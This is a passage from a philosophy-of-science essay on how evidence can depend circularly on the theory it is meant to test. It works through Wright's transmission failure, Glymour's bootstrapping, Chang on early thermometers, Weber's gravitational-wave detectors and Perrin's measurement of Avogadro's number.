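Jones's kick is good evidence of a goal, and there are no goals without a game. But suppose the spectator is near a film studio and knows that the scene is as likely to be staged as real. The kick then gives the spectator no adequate reason to believe that Jones scored. If a bystander says that the match is genuine, the kick does justify belief in a goal. But it would be absurd for the spectator to then infer from the goal that a game is taking place, because the spectator's only reason to believe in the game is what the bystander said.

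At an ordinary match the argument fails in a different way. Crowds, teams and referees seldom appear without a real game, so the scene is direct evidence that one is taking place. Wright imagines that the spectator notices the assistant referee's raised flag, which puts the goal in doubt. The spectator still has as much reason to believe that a game is taking place, which shows that this reason never depended on the goal.

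In all these versions, a spectator who has justification for believing in the goal also has justification for believing in the game. Philosophers call this closure, and Wright does not question it. Transmission fails, however, because the spectator's justification for believing in the game doesn't come from the justification for believing in the goal. Wright explains such failures generally by arguing that evidence often supports a claim only together with background information. If the claim implies some of that information, the evidence cannot support the information by way of the claim.

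Wright had already used the football example in a 1985 lecture, reissued in *Facts and certainty* (2018), where he compared it with voting. Jones's cross on a ballot paper shows that he has voted only if an election is taking place. In a society that held practice elections as often as fire drills, watching him mark the paper would not settle whether the election was real.

The cloud chamber with the invented numbers is like the ordinary match. The line directly supports the existence of electrons, and it also supports the claim that an electron made it. A physicist who lists "a line formed" and "an electron left it" as two pieces of evidence counts the line twice. If lines were equally common with and without electrons, the chamber would be like the film studio. Physicists who already believed in electrons could still report seeing many of them, but those reports would give no reason to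 believe that electrons exist.

### Transmission failure in probabilities

In 2004 Samir Okasha tried to derive Wright's diagnosis from the probability calculus. Let *E* be the kick, *G* the goal and *M* the match. Okasha's conditions are:

1. P(*G* | *E* and *M*) > P(*G* | *M*): given a match, the kick makes a goal more probable.
2. P(*G* | *E*) ≤ P(*G*): otherwise it does not.
3. *G* implies *M*.

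It follows that P(*M* | *E*) ≤ P(*M*), so the kick does not confirm that there is a match. Because *G* implies *M*, P(*G* | *E*) equals P(*G* | *E* and *M*) × P(*M* | *E*), and P(*G*) equals P(*G* | *M*) × P(*M*). By condition 2, P(*G* | *E*) is no larger than P(*G*), but by condition 1, P(*G* | *E* and *M*) is larger than P(*G* | *M*). Therefore P(*M* | *E*) cannot exceed P(*M*).

Luca Moretti objects in *Wright, Okasha and Chandler on transmission failure* (2012) that condition 2 is false in most of Wright's own examples. Some more invented numbers show why. Suppose a match and a film shoot are equally likely, a kick between the posts occurs in 2% of minutes in either, and nine in ten such kicks in a match count as goals. The probability of a goal in a given minute is 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.9, or 0.009. Once the spectator sees the kick, it rises fiftyfold to 0.45, while the probability of a match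 stays at 0.5. So Okasha's conclusion is true here, but his proof doesn't explain why.

Moretti's alternative, which modifies a proposal by Jake Chandler, counts a belief as justified only if its probability is above some threshold, say 0.8. *E* then provides a first justification for *M* by way of *G* only if *E* raises *G* above the threshold and *M* was not already above it. Near the studio, *G* reaches only 0.45, so *G* has no justification to transmit to *M*. If the bystander raises the probability of a match to 0.98, the kick raises *G* to 0.88, but *M* was already above the threshold before the kick. This account fits Wright's description much better, though the choice of 0.8 is arbitrary.

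Wright himself doubts that changes in probability can define transmission failure, because evidence can supply a reason for a belief while lowering its probability. In *Replies Part IV* (2012), he describes 21 cards lying face down, five of them red, with one red ace among them. Someone who picks a card can be about 95% confident that it isn't the red ace, but should drop to 80% on learning that the card is red. A newcomer who learned only that the card was one of five red cards, and that just one of the five was an ace, would gain a good first reason to believe that it isn't the red ace.

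Evidence that depends on a belief can also strengthen that belief. Wright imagines being told that a small, restless flock has fewer than thirty sheep, and then counting 28. He wouldn't have trusted the count on its own, but together with what he was told, it makes him more confident that there are fewer than thirty. Moretti and Piazza, in *When warrant transmits and when it doesn’t*, also discuss how inferences can improve the justification of existing beliefs. Physicists who have some independent reason to believe in electrons may thus gain a little more reason from readings they could not otherwise have trusted, although those readings could not have given them their first reason.

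### Whether an experience can justify what it presupposes

Wright's main target was an argument by G. E. Moore, who held up his hand and reasoned that here was a hand, so there was a material world. Wright thinks that Moore's experience justifies him in believing that he has a hand only if he has independent justification for believing in a material world. Jim Pryor disagrees. He holds that an experience of a hand immediately justifies the belief that there is a hand, a view that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transmission of Justification and Warrant* (2013) calls dogmatism. On this view, evidence of a hallucination would defeat the justification, but Moore does not have to rule out hallucinations first.

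Jeffrey's rule can represent such a view, since it lets an experience change the probability of "here is a hand" directly, without a neutral description of the experience. A physicist might claim the same for *D*. After years of looking at photographs, the physicist simply sees an electron's track, and perhaps that is reason enough to believe *D*.

Roger White's probabilistic argument against dogmatism makes this harder to accept. Let *R* be the hypothesis that there are no electrons and that a hidden defect makes the chamber produce lines that look exactly like this one. *R* predicts the physicist's experience *E*, so having the experience cannot make *R* less probable. *D* is false if *R* is true. Therefore

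P(*D* | *E*) ≤ P(not-*R* | *E*) ≤ P(not-*R*).

To end up 90% confident of *D*, the physicist must have been at least 90% confident beforehand that there was no such defect. The same reasoning applies to the hypotheses that concerned White, such as that one is a handless brain in a vat. A dogmatist can answer that being confident beforehand is not the same as needing a justification beforehand, and the dispute about hands remains unresolved.

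The outcome of this dispute may not matter for electrons. Pryor concedes that Moore's argument can't persuade a sceptic, who has reason to distrust the experience that Moore appeals to. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transmission and Transmission Failure in Epistemology* distinguishes between justifying a conclusion and resolving someone's doubt about it. If Pryor's view extended to trained physicists, they might be justified in believing *D* on sight, but they still couldn't offer it as evidence to anyone who doubted that electrons exist.

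Annalisa Coliva takes a middle position. She holds that experience justifies beliefs about hands only for people who assume that there is a material world, though nobody can justify that assumption. Wright thinks that people are entitled to accept it without evidence. Both proposals are meant for beliefs so general that independent evidence seems impossible to find. The belief that electrons exist is not that general, so one can look for independent evidence of them, just as one can look for a bystander at the football match.

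### Davey on explanations that need no comparison

Davey (2023), in *On Inferring Explanations and Inference to the Best Explanation*, argues that people are often justified in believing an explanation without comparing it with any other. He imagines coming home to find a houseplant in pieces, his dog's pawprints around it, and the dog cowering in a corner with soil on its nose, and he infers that the dog tore up the plant. Davey says that the evidence justifies this belief by itself, given what he knows about dogs and plants. He calls this immediate explanatory inference. On the usual account, he is justified because this explanation is better than its rivals.

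Davey denies that any comparison of hypotheses justifies the inference about the dog, which is a stronger claim than that the thought comes quickly. Most people answer 48 at once when asked for 6 × 8, but a calculation still justifies the answer. If Davey is right, the bad-set objection does not apply to inferences like the one about the dog, because nobody has chosen the best hypothesis from a set.

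Whether Davey also avoids circular reasoning depends on what he counts as evidence. "My dog's pawprints" presupposes that the dog walked there, though not that it tore up the plant. This is harmless as long as nobody disputes that the dog walked there. But Davey also imagines learning of a local burglar who uproots houseplants and frames dogs. He would then have to describe the evidence as "prints of this shape" and give a reason to blame the dog rather than the burglar.

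The risk is greater when the existence of the supposed cause is in dispute. Davey allows inferences to rely heavily on background knowledge, and if a physicist's background knowledge includes electrons, "an electron left this line" will seem irresistible. The inference then has the fault that Wright described, because it relies on what it is supposed to establish. Asking what else could have made the line might expose the problem, but Davey thinks this is unnecessary once the evidence is sufficient. He warns that a feeling of conviction justifies nothing and that bias can undermine an inference, but he offers no general test for when bias has done so and doubts that there is one.

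Comparison is also harder to eliminate than Davey suggests. In the invented example, the line supports the existence of electrons only to the extent that it would be improbable without them. If the probability of a line without electrons were 0.01 instead of 0.4, a single line would raise the probability of *H* to 0.97, and the inference might well feel immediate. Davey could reply that the 0.01 is part of the physicist's background knowledge and that no one has to work it out, but a doubter would still want to know where it came from.

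Davey's main scientific case raises the same difficulty. In 1905 Einstein's special theory of relativity explained the known experiments more simply than its rivals did, and Davey thinks this made it only a promising conjecture. Belief became justified over the following decades, as experimenters precisely confirmed the theory's predictions. But his list of what justified the belief includes "the dismal failure of its rivals", so the comparison with rivals still seems to be part of the evidence.

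Davey describes the evidence more carefully when an object's existence is in doubt. In his example, a telescope seems to show a body where nobody expected one. One scientist infers that the body is there and another infers an observational error, but both can accept that the telescope seems to show a body. Davey expects them to settle the matter by finding a fault in the telescope or by repeating the observation with different telescopes in other places.

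## Measurements that rely on the theory being tested

Scientists who disagree about whether a body exists can usually agree on what a telescope seems to show. They find it harder to agree on a theory-dependent measurement, such as the momentum a physicist calculates from a curved line of droplets. A trolley's mass is a more everyday example, because all the familiar ways of measuring mass rely on laws of mechanics.

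### Sneed's problem with force and mass

The American philosopher Joseph Sneed stated this difficulty in general terms in 1971. Mapping Ignorance's *On theory and observation (4)* explains that, until then, philosophers had mostly used "theoretical" to mean "unobservable". Sneed called a quantity theoretical relative to a particular theory if every method of measuring it presupposes that the theory is true of some system. Mass and force are theoretical relative to mechanics, but distance and time are not.

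Suppose a physicist tests Newton's second law, *F* = *ma*, on a trolley pulled by a spring. A ruler and a clock are enough to find the acceleration. To find the force, the physicist measures how far the spring has stretched and applies Hooke's law, by which the force is proportional to the stretch. But somebody had to calibrate the spring, probably by hanging weights from it and assuming that its pull balanced each weight once the weight hung still. That assumption is the second law for an acceleration of zero. To find the mass, the physicist uses a balance, which means assuming that the forces on the two pans are equal when they come to rest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also lists the law of gravitation among the laws that such methods depend on.

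The physicist can test mechanics on the trolley only by assuming that it holds for the spring and the balance. Testing it on the balance would require measuring the forces on the pans, which would mean assuming mechanics for another system. This chain of assumptions either returns to the trolley, making the reasoning circular, or never ends. A doubter has to accept only that if the spring and the balance obey mechanics, the trolley does too.

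### Claiming only that some values exist

Sneed's solution uses a device that the British philosopher Frank Ramsey invented in the 1920s. Mapping Ignorance's *On theory and observation (2)* (2022) credits Rudolf Carnap with making it popular around the 1960s. Write a theory as *T*(*o*, *m*, *f*), where *o* stands for the distances and times, *m* for the masses and *f* for the forces. Ramsey replaces the disputed quantities with variables and claims only that something fits:

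∃*x*∃*y* *T*(*o*, *x*, *y*)

The claim is that some masses *x* and *y* satisfy the laws and agree with the measured distances and times. Philosophers call this claim the theory's Ramsey sentence. The physicist can test the theory without first measuring a mass, because the only question is whether suitable masses exist.

This claim is almost empty for the second law alone. However a trolley moves, one can set its mass to 1 and the force on it equal to its acceleration, and the law will hold. Sneed therefore includes other laws and what he called constraints, which connect different systems. One constraint is that a body has the same mass in every system it belongs to.

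An example with three trolleys shows how this produces a test. The physicist releases a compressed spring between trolleys A and B on a smooth, level track. By Newton's third law the spring pushes both equally hard, so *m*<sub>A</sub>*a*<sub>A</sub> = *m*<sub>B</sub>*a*<sub>B</sub>. If A accelerates twice as fast as B, B has twice A's mass. If B then accelerates three times as fast as C in a second trial, C has three times B's mass. A must then accelerate six times as fast as C when those two are tested together. If it accelerates only five times as fast, no three masses satisfy the laws, and the Ramsey sentence is false. The test needs only a ruler and a clock, but it assumes that nothing else, such as friction or a hidden magnet, affects the trolleys.

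If the ratio is six, masses of 1, 2 and 6 will fit, but so will 10, 20 and 60, which differ only in the choice of unit. More seriously, the Ramsey sentence leaves open what sort of thing has these values. In 1928 the mathematician M. H. A. Newman, criticising a similar idea of Bertrand Russell's, pointed out that a claim of the form "there are some relations with this structure" is very easy to satisfy. Later work made this exact by showing that a theory's Ramsey sentence is true as long as the theory is right about everything observable and the world contains the right number of things to fill the other roles. The Ramsey sentence of a theory of electrons therefore adds little to the claim that the theory is right about droplets and photographs.

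The Ramsey sentence is therefore useful as a neutral description, but it is a poor substitute for an argument that mass, or the electron, is real. A doubter can accept that the trolleys' ratios multiply as they do. A believer can then argue that this is because each trolley really has a mass, and the doubter can look for a better explanation.

### Working backwards within a framework

Curiel (2018), in *Framework Confirmation by Newtonian Abduction*, distinguishes a framework, such as Newtonian mechanics, from the theories that physicists formulate within it, such as Newton's theory of gravity or the theory of viscous fluids. This distinction helps explain why the second law rules out so little by itself. The law is a template that implies nothing definite about planets until someone adds a law for the force on them.

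Physicists can find such a law by assuming the framework and working backwards from the motions, a method Curiel calls Newtonian abduction. For example, a planet that travels round a circular orbit of radius *r* in time *t* accelerates towards the centre at 4π²*r*/*t*². Kepler's third law is *t*² = *cr*³, with the same constant *c* for every planet. Substituting this gives an acceleration of 4π²/(*cr*²), which is inversely proportional to the square of the distance. The steps also work in reverse, so the pattern in the orbits and the law of force imply each other, given the framework.

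The framework alone does not determine how the force varies with distance. If *t*² had been proportional to *r*² instead, the same calculation would have produced a force that falls off as 1/*r*. The orbits are therefore good evidence about the force. It is less clear whether they are evidence for the framework, because it could have accommodated either pattern. Michael Friedman has argued that nothing can confirm a framework in the standard sense, because scientists already use it to interpret the evidence and the reasoning would be circular. Curiel disagrees, and argues that successful derivations of this kind support the framework as a whole.

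The derivation alone seems weak support, since physicists could have derived some force from any regular pattern of orbits. The support is stronger when they apply the result to something they did not use to obtain it. The moon is about 60 times as far from the centre of the earth as an apple on a tree, so if the force on both obeys the same inverse-square law, the moon's acceleration towards the earth should be about 1/3,600 of the apple's. The apple accelerates at 9.8 metres per second squared, so the moon should accelerate at about 0.0027. Calculating the moon's acceleration from the size and period of its orbit also gives 0.0027, and the result could have been quite different.

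### Glymour's bootstrapping

In *Theory and Evidence* (1980), the American philosopher Clark Glymour built a general account of evidence on this kind of reasoning, which he called bootstrapping. He had little patience with Sneed's approach, and a review of *Theory and Evidence* quotes his verdict that it was "a paradigm of misplaced rigor". What Glymour wanted to explain was relevance, or why a piece of evidence supports one part of a theory and not another. Christensen (1983), in *Glymour on Evidential Relevance*, gives a rough statement of the account. Evidence *E* confirms a hypothesis *H* relative to a theory if:

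1. *E* and *H* are consistent with the theory;
2. one can use parts of the theory to compute from *E* a value for every quantity that *H* mentions;
3. these values agree with *H*;
4. other possible evidence of the same kind would, through the same computation, have produced values that conflict with *H*.

The gas law is a simple example. For a fixed amount of gas, *PV* = *kT*, where *P* is the pressure, *V* is the volume, *T* is the absolute temperature and *k* is a constant that depends on the amount of gas. No instrument measures *k* directly. The table gives one set of invented readings and two possible outcomes for a second set.

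| | Pressure (kilopascals) | Volume (litres) | Temperature (kelvin) | *PV*/*T* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 100 | 3.0 | 300 | 1.00 |
| Second set, if the law holds | 150 | 2.4 | 360 | 1.00 |
| Second set, if it fails | 150 | 2.0 | 360 | 0.83 |

The physicist uses the law and the first set of readings to compute that *k* is 1.00. This does not test the law, because any three readings would have given some value for *k*. But with *k* fixed, the law implies that the gas at 150 kilopascals and 360 kelvin will have a volume of 1.00 × 360 / 150, or 2.4 litres, so a volume of 2.0 litres would refute the law.

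The physicist has used the gas law in testing it. Glymour originally allowed this, and it came to be known as "macho-bootstrapping", according to *Bootstrap Confirmation Made Quantitative*. It does not undermine the test here, since the second set of readings can still contradict the law. The doubter can also leave out *k* and note that *PV*/*T* came to 1.00 both times. The claim that some single number *k* fits both sets is the Ramsey sentence of the gas law, so the two approaches agree about this case.

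Glymour's main example came from astronomy. If we assume Kepler's first two laws, three well-chosen observations of Mars are enough to compute its orbit, and a fourth can then test those laws. The third law requires only that the ratio *t*²/*r*³ be the same for every planet. An astronomer can compute this ratio for Mars from observations of Mars alone, but no number of them can test the law without observations of at least one other planet.

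### Christensen's counterexamples

Christensen found computations that satisfy all four conditions but are worthless as tests. Consider a theory with two parts, that all ravens are black and that everything is God. According to this theory, everything is God, and everything is either black or not a raven. The theory therefore implies that a thing is God if and only if it is black or not a raven. An observer who sees a black raven can use this statement to compute that the bird is God, which agrees with the second part of the theory but is obviously no evidence for it. The observer would have computed that a white raven is not God, so even condition 4 holds.

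The same trick works on Kepler's third law. If all three laws are true, then so are these statements:

- If Mars obeys the first two laws, the ratio for Venus equals the ratio for Mars.
- If Mars disobeys the first two laws, the ratio for Venus is twice the ratio for Mars.

(The second is true only in the technical sense that its "if" clause is false.) An astronomer could use them to "test" the third law by watching Mars, without ever looking at Venus.

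Glymour replied in 1983 that his formal definition was at fault and that one extra rule would fix it. Roughly, the statement used to compute a quantity must restrict that quantity independently of the hypothesis being tested. If everything is God, the statement about ravens reduces to "if it is a raven, it is black", which has nothing to do with God, so the rule excludes it. He admitted that the rule would also exclude some good reasoning, but he preferred a "narrow minded" theory of confirmation to a "gullible" one.

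*The Irrelevance of Bootstrapping* (Christensen 1990) argues that Glymour's repaired account is both too narrow and too broad. It is too narrow because it rejects some ordinary medical reasoning. Suppose a scientist believes that AIDS patients have a certain antibody exactly when they carry a certain virus. Finding the antibody in patients would then sensibly support the hypothesis that all of them carry the virus, but Glymour's rule does not allow this inference.

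To show that the account is still gullible, Christensen imagines someone who holds three beliefs:

- All and only Zoroastrians will have eternal life.
- Anyone who wears a sudra, a religious shirt, is a Zoroastrian.
- All and only Zoroastrians pray to Ahura Mazda.

It follows that all and only those who pray to Ahura Mazda will have eternal life. This person now sees a neighbour in a sudra praying to Ahura Mazda. He infers from the shirt that the neighbour is a Zoroastrian, and from the prayer that the neighbour will live for ever. Glymour's revised account counts this as confirming the belief about eternal life. But someone who thinks that Zoroastrians are the only people who will *not* live for ever could cite the same neighbour as support.

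A better logical rule would not help, because it could not separate the prayer example from a legitimate inference of the same form that Christensen describes. An archaeologist believes that all and only the tribes of one group spoke a certain language, that any tribe with a certain script spoke it, and that all and only the tribes of that group lived in a certain kind of dwelling. Finding that one tribe had both the script and the dwellings supports the claim that the group spoke the language. The difference is that an archaeologist could have reason to connect the dwellings with the group without knowing what anyone spoke, whereas people connect prayer with eternal life only because they already believe the claim they are testing. *Toward A Defensible Bootstrapping* (1995) tries to save Glymour's account by adding a condition based on the variety of the evidence, and claims that this avoids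 Christensen's examples.

Christensen's examples show that condition 4 is too weak. A white raven would have produced a result against pantheism, but only because the claim about ravens was false. The contrary evidence must be likely to turn up if *H* itself is false. The gas law meets this stricter condition, because if *PV*/*T* is not constant, someone who takes readings at enough pressures and temperatures should find out.

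### Thermometers before there was a theory of temperature

The gas law test assumes that the physicist can already measure temperature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theoretical Terms in Science* mentions the gas thermometer, which is based on the gas law. Suppose the physicist uses a sealed flask of air as the thermometer and heats an identical flask beside it. The pressures in the two flasks will rise together whether or not pressure is proportional to temperature, so this experiment could never refute the law.

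The first makers of thermometers had no law of temperature. *Inventing Temperature* (2004), by the philosopher and historian Hasok Chang, studies how they managed without one. NYU lecture notes on the book, also titled *Inventing Temperature*, quote Edmond Halley complaining in 1693 that each workman graduated thermometers by a private standard. The makers needed fixed points, events that always happen at the same temperature, such as the boiling of water. But checking that water always boils at the same temperature apparently requires a thermometer that already works.

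Even with two fixed points, the numbers in between are a problem. A maker can mark 0 where the liquid stands in melting ice and 100 where it stands in boiling water, and divide the distance into 100 equal parts. This assumes that the liquid expands evenly as it gets hotter. The NYU notes reproduce Chang's figures for three liquids:

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
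| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

The thermometers agree at 0 and 100 because their makers marked them that way. Elsewhere they disagree, so at most one of these liquids can expand evenly. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement ("nomic" means "concerning laws"). One needs the law connecting a liquid's height to temperature to work out the temperature from the height, but discovering that law by experiment would require comparing heights with temperatures, which nobody yet knows how to measure.

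In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault found a way to test thermometers without knowing any true temperature. He assumed only that a bath has one temperature at a time, so thermometers of the same kind should agree in the same bath even if he made them differently. Mercury thermometers made from different sorts of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled to different densities agreed closely. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* stresses that this was not a final proof, since Regnault could always have varied something else. A kind of thermometer could also pass his test and still be wrong if all thermometers of that kind shared the same error. But he could rule out a kind that failed without relying on any theory of heat.

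Chang describes the longer history as "epistemic iteration". People begin with a standard they cannot fully justify, use it to build a better one, and then use the better one to correct the first. At first they trusted thermometers partly because the liquid rose in things that felt warmer. Later they trusted thermometers over their own hands, for example when lukewarm water felt cold to a hand that had just been in hot water.

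Around 1850 the British physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, used the theory of heat engines to define temperature without referring to any particular substance. To find out how far an air thermometer departed from this definition, he and James Joule forced gases through a porous plug and measured the small change in temperature with ordinary thermometers. They used an uncorrected scale to calculate corrections to similar scales. This worked because the corrections were small, so an error in the scale had very little effect on them. If each round of correction had required a larger correction than the last, Thomson would have had to give up either the thermometers or the theory.

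### Weber's detectors and the experimenter's regress

Nobody doubted that Regnault's baths were hot, but the circle is harder to escape when scientists don't know whether there is anything to measure. In the late 1960s the American physicist Joseph Weber claimed to have detected gravitational waves, the ripples in space that Einstein's general theory of relativity predicts. His detectors were large aluminium bars, which a passing wave should set vibrating. Described without assuming that the waves exist, his evidence was that two bars a long way apart appeared to be disturbed at the same moment more often than chance would explain. He reported about 1,000 times as many events as physicists expected from Einstein's theory, according to Nautilus' *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos*, and six other experiments found none.

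The sociologist Harry Collins followed the dispute from 1972 and generalized from it in *Changing Order* (1985). Physicists think a result is correct if a good detector produced it, and a detector is good if it gives correct results. If strong waves were reaching the earth, the six detectors that found nothing were bad, and if not, Weber's was. Physicists could not tell which detectors were bad without one they already trusted. Collins calls this the experimenter's regress. In his view, experiments alone could not end the regress, so physicists ended it by negotiation, in which their careers and interests played a part.

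The physicist and historian Allan Franklin disagrees, arguing in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* that physicists had good reasons to reject Weber's claim. One was calibration, which means testing an instrument on something known. An astronomer with a new spectrometer can check that it reproduces the known lines in hydrogen's light. Weber's critics sent pulses of known energy into their bars and detected them. When the critics used Weber's preferred procedure to analyse the pulses, they failed to detect them, and so did Weber.

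Collins replies that calibration need not end the regress, because one can dispute whether an artificial pulse affects a bar as a gravitational wave would. Weber could have held out longer if he had refused to accept the pulses as a fair test. Collins's point is logically correct. Boyd, in *Epistemology of Experimental Physics*, agrees that useful calibration involves a signal other than the one an experiment is meant to find, so it always relies on assumptions established earlier. But scientists, Boyd adds, hold those assumptions tentatively and may have to revise them if later results conflict.

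Weber suggested a relevant difference between waves and pulses. His bars might contain stored energy that a wave could release, which would make them far more sensitive than anyone had calculated. In 1973 Ronald Drever and colleagues tested this idea on their own detector. For two months they injected pulses too weak to detect, and none became detectable. They also injected series of five equal pulses, reasoning that the first would leave less stored energy for the rest, but saw no significant change in the response. Weber could still have saved his claim by saying that only a gravitational wave releases the energy, but then no calibration could have counted against it.

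Weber also argued that the real waves lasted longer than his critics assumed, so their analysis would miss them. The critics then searched for long pulses and also ran Weber's procedure on their data, but still found nothing.

Some of the evidence against Weber did not depend on calibration. His group had made a programming error that created false coincidences. Weber also reported coincidences between two detectors in data recorded four hours apart. A gravitational wave travels at the speed of light and crosses the earth in a fraction of a second, so it could not have caused these. Weber's analysis could therefore produce apparent detections when there were no waves. People who disagree about whether gravitational waves exist can agree on this, and it is probably the strongest point against him.

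Collins was nevertheless right that more than experiments was involved. Critics had accused Weber of adjusting the threshold above which he counted a disturbance, and in 1976 he published results for a range of thresholds to show that the excess did not depend on it. Nautilus reports that nobody replied, because by then Weber had lost all credibility in the field. (Physicists eventually detected gravitational waves in 2015, with a very different kind of instrument.)

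The two sides disagree less than they first appear to. Collins denies ever claiming that the critics behaved irrationally. Franklin concedes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics* that Weber's case is unusual, because in most experiments nobody has reason to question the signal used for calibration. Collins described a physicist who struggled to build a new type of laser, and admitted that this case involved no regress, since a laser that can vaporise concrete obviously works.

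### Whether the result could have gone the other way

Scientists may assume a disputed theory when they make a measurement, provided that the result could still count against the theory. Ramsey, Glymour, Chang and Franklin all rely on some version of this condition, and Christensen showed that the result must be able to count against the tested claim itself.

It can be hard to tell whether an experiment meets the condition. The Italian physicist Giacomo Morpurgo searched for free quarks, particles that would carry one or two thirds of the electron's charge. At first his apparatus gave charges of every size. He moved its charged plates further apart, obtained only whole multiples of the electron's charge, and concluded that the apparatus was now working. The sociologist Andrew Pickering treats this as a case of a scientist adjusting the apparatus and the theory until they supported each other.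 Franklin replies that earlier experiments had firmly established that charge comes in whole units, so an apparatus that did not reproduce this result was clearly faulty.

Franklin's reply shows why Morpurgo was right to distrust his first results, but it doesn't fully answer the worry, because Morpurgo checked his apparatus using the rule he was testing, that charges come in whole units. By adjusting the apparatus until he saw only whole units, he might have made it unable to show anything else. But an object with a third of a unit of charge would probably still have registered as a third after he moved the plates, since moving them does not round charges to whole numbers. If so, his failure to find any such object was real evidence against free quarks.

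## Atoms and gravitational waves: evidence gathered with the theory's help

In 1908 the French physicist Jean Perrin began work on measuring Avogadro's number, *N*, using a theory that assumes molecules exist. *N* is the number of molecules in 32 grams of oxygen or in the equivalent amount of any other substance. Chemists already knew the relative weights of molecules, but chemistry could not supply the actual weights. Perrin (1926) pointed out in *Discontinuous Structure of Matter* that chemists' formulas would all stay the same if atoms were a thousand times smaller.

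The description "Perrin measured the number of molecules in 32 grams of oxygen" presupposes that molecules exist. To describe his work neutrally, we have to trace it from the microscope to the final number and note which steps refer to molecules.

### Grains that never settle

Perrin worked with tiny grains of resin in water. Under a microscope, such grains never stop jittering, a motion named after the botanist Robert Brown, who described it in 1827. Perrin's book *Atoms* (1913) considers and rejects the ordinary causes one might suspect. Vibration is not the cause, because the physicist Louis-Georges Gouy saw the same motion at night in the country as on a table shaken by traffic. Currents would carry neighbouring grains together, but the grains move independently. The motion continues even in drops of liquid sealed inside quartz for thousands of years.

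A doubter can accept all this and agree that something inside the liquid keeps the grains moving, but Perrin went further. When someone pours water into a glass, the motion scatters into smaller and smaller parts of the liquid, and the jittering grains show that this scattering stops somewhere. Perrin could explain why it stops if the liquid consisted of elastic particles, but he did not see how it could stop in a continuous liquid. This argument is weak by itself, because somebody else might have thought of a way, but the measurements made it much stronger.

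### Counting grains at different heights

Air gets thinner with height, and a gas with heavier molecules thins out faster. Perrin guessed that grains in water would behave like the molecules of an extremely heavy gas.

Perrin needed grains of equal size. He dissolved gamboge, a yellow resin, in alcohol, added water so that the resin came out as microscopic spheres, and sorted the spheres in a centrifuge. In his most careful sorting, a kilogram of gamboge and several months of daily work yielded a few tenths of a gram of usable grains. He then let a suspension of the grains stand in a closed cell about a tenth of a millimetre deep. Perrin (1909) reports in *Mouvement brownien et réalité moléculaire* that the number of grains at each level stopped changing after about three hours and was much the same a fortnight later. Microbes sometimes got in and stirred up the grains, but the earlier distribution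 returned once he had waited two or three days for the microbes to starve.

In the series he trusted most, he counted 13,000 grains at heights of 5, 35, 65 and 95 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre). The concentrations were proportional to 100, 47, 22.6 and 12. A fall by exactly the same factor at each step, as in the density of a gas, could have given 100, 48, 23 and 11.1.

To get from these counts to *N*, Perrin used a formula that can be written as

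ln(*n*<sub>0</sub>/*n*) = *N* × (4/3)π*a*³(Δ − δ)*gh* / *RT*

Here *n*<sub>0</sub> and *n* are the concentrations at two levels a height *h* apart, *a* is the radius of a grain, Δ and δ are the densities of the resin and the water, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, *T* is the absolute temperature, and *R* is the gas constant, which anyone can find from the pressure and volume of a gas. Perrin's grains had a radius of 0.212 micrometres and were denser than water by 0.2067 grams per cubic centimetre, and the water was at 20 °C. The calculation then goes as follows:

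1. The volume of a grain, (4/3)π*a*³, is 3.99 × 10⁻²⁰ cubic metres.
2. Its weight in water, after subtracting the buoyancy, is 8.09 × 10⁻¹⁷ newtons.
3. *RT* is 8.314 × 293, or 2,436 joules.
4. The lowest and highest levels are 90 micrometres apart, and ln(100/12) is 2.12.
5. So *N* is 2,436 × 2.12 / (8.09 × 10⁻¹⁷ × 9.0 × 10⁻⁵), or about 7.1 × 10²³.

Perrin's own result from these measurements was 7.05 × 10²³. The modern value is 6.02 × 10²³.

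A doubter can check the first four steps, and molecules enter only in the fifth. If one applies the mechanics of a gas to the grains, which are visible, the counts give a grain's mean kinetic energy, *W*, as about 5.2 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Perrin then assumed that a molecule at the same temperature has the same mean energy. In the theory of gases that energy is 3*RT*/2*N*, so *N* = 3*RT*/2*W*. Van Fraassen (2008) notes in *The perils of Perrin, in the hands of philosophers* that Perrin admitted nobody could assert this assumption without hesitation, but thought it plausible enough to be worth pursuing.

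Without the assumption, 3*RT*/2*W* is only a number calculated from temperatures, densities and counts. This number was nearly the same for very different grains, a result that does not depend on the assumption. Perrin and his assistants used two resins and grains whose masses differed by a factor of 40. Every series gave a value between 6.5 and 7.5 × 10²³, except for one poorly cleaned batch, which gave only a range from 5 to 8 × 10²³.

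The result could easily have been different. Perrin observed that before the experiment nobody could have ruled out the grains spreading evenly through such a shallow cell, which would have made the number zero, or all sinking to the bottom, which would have made it infinite.

### Measuring how far the grains move

Albert Einstein had proposed another method in 1905. A grain's path is too tangled to follow, so the observer records only where the grain is at the start and end of a fixed time *t*. Einstein's formula gives the average of the squared displacement along one horizontal direction:

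⟨*x*²⟩ = (*RT*/*N*) × *t* / (3π*aζ*)

The new symbol *ζ* is the viscosity of the liquid. Perrin measured many displacements, for example over one minute, and solved for *N*. Using different grains and liquids whose viscosities differed by a factor of up to 125, he and his collaborators obtained values from 5.5 to 7.2 × 10²³. His best early value, 6.9 × 10²³, came from grains that started only 6 micrometres above the bottom. A collaborator, René Costantin, later found that a nearby wall slows the grains, and measurements further from the walls gave 6.4 × 10²³.

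As before, molecules enter this calculation through the assumption that grains have the same mean energy as they do. The formula also assumes Stokes's law, which gives the speed at which a small sphere falls through a liquid. *Brownian Motion*, a commentary in the edition of Einstein's papers, mentions that Perrin checked this law for his grains after critics had questioned it. For the gamboge grains above, the law gave a radius of 0.213 micrometres, and counting the grains in a suspension of known strength gave 0.212.

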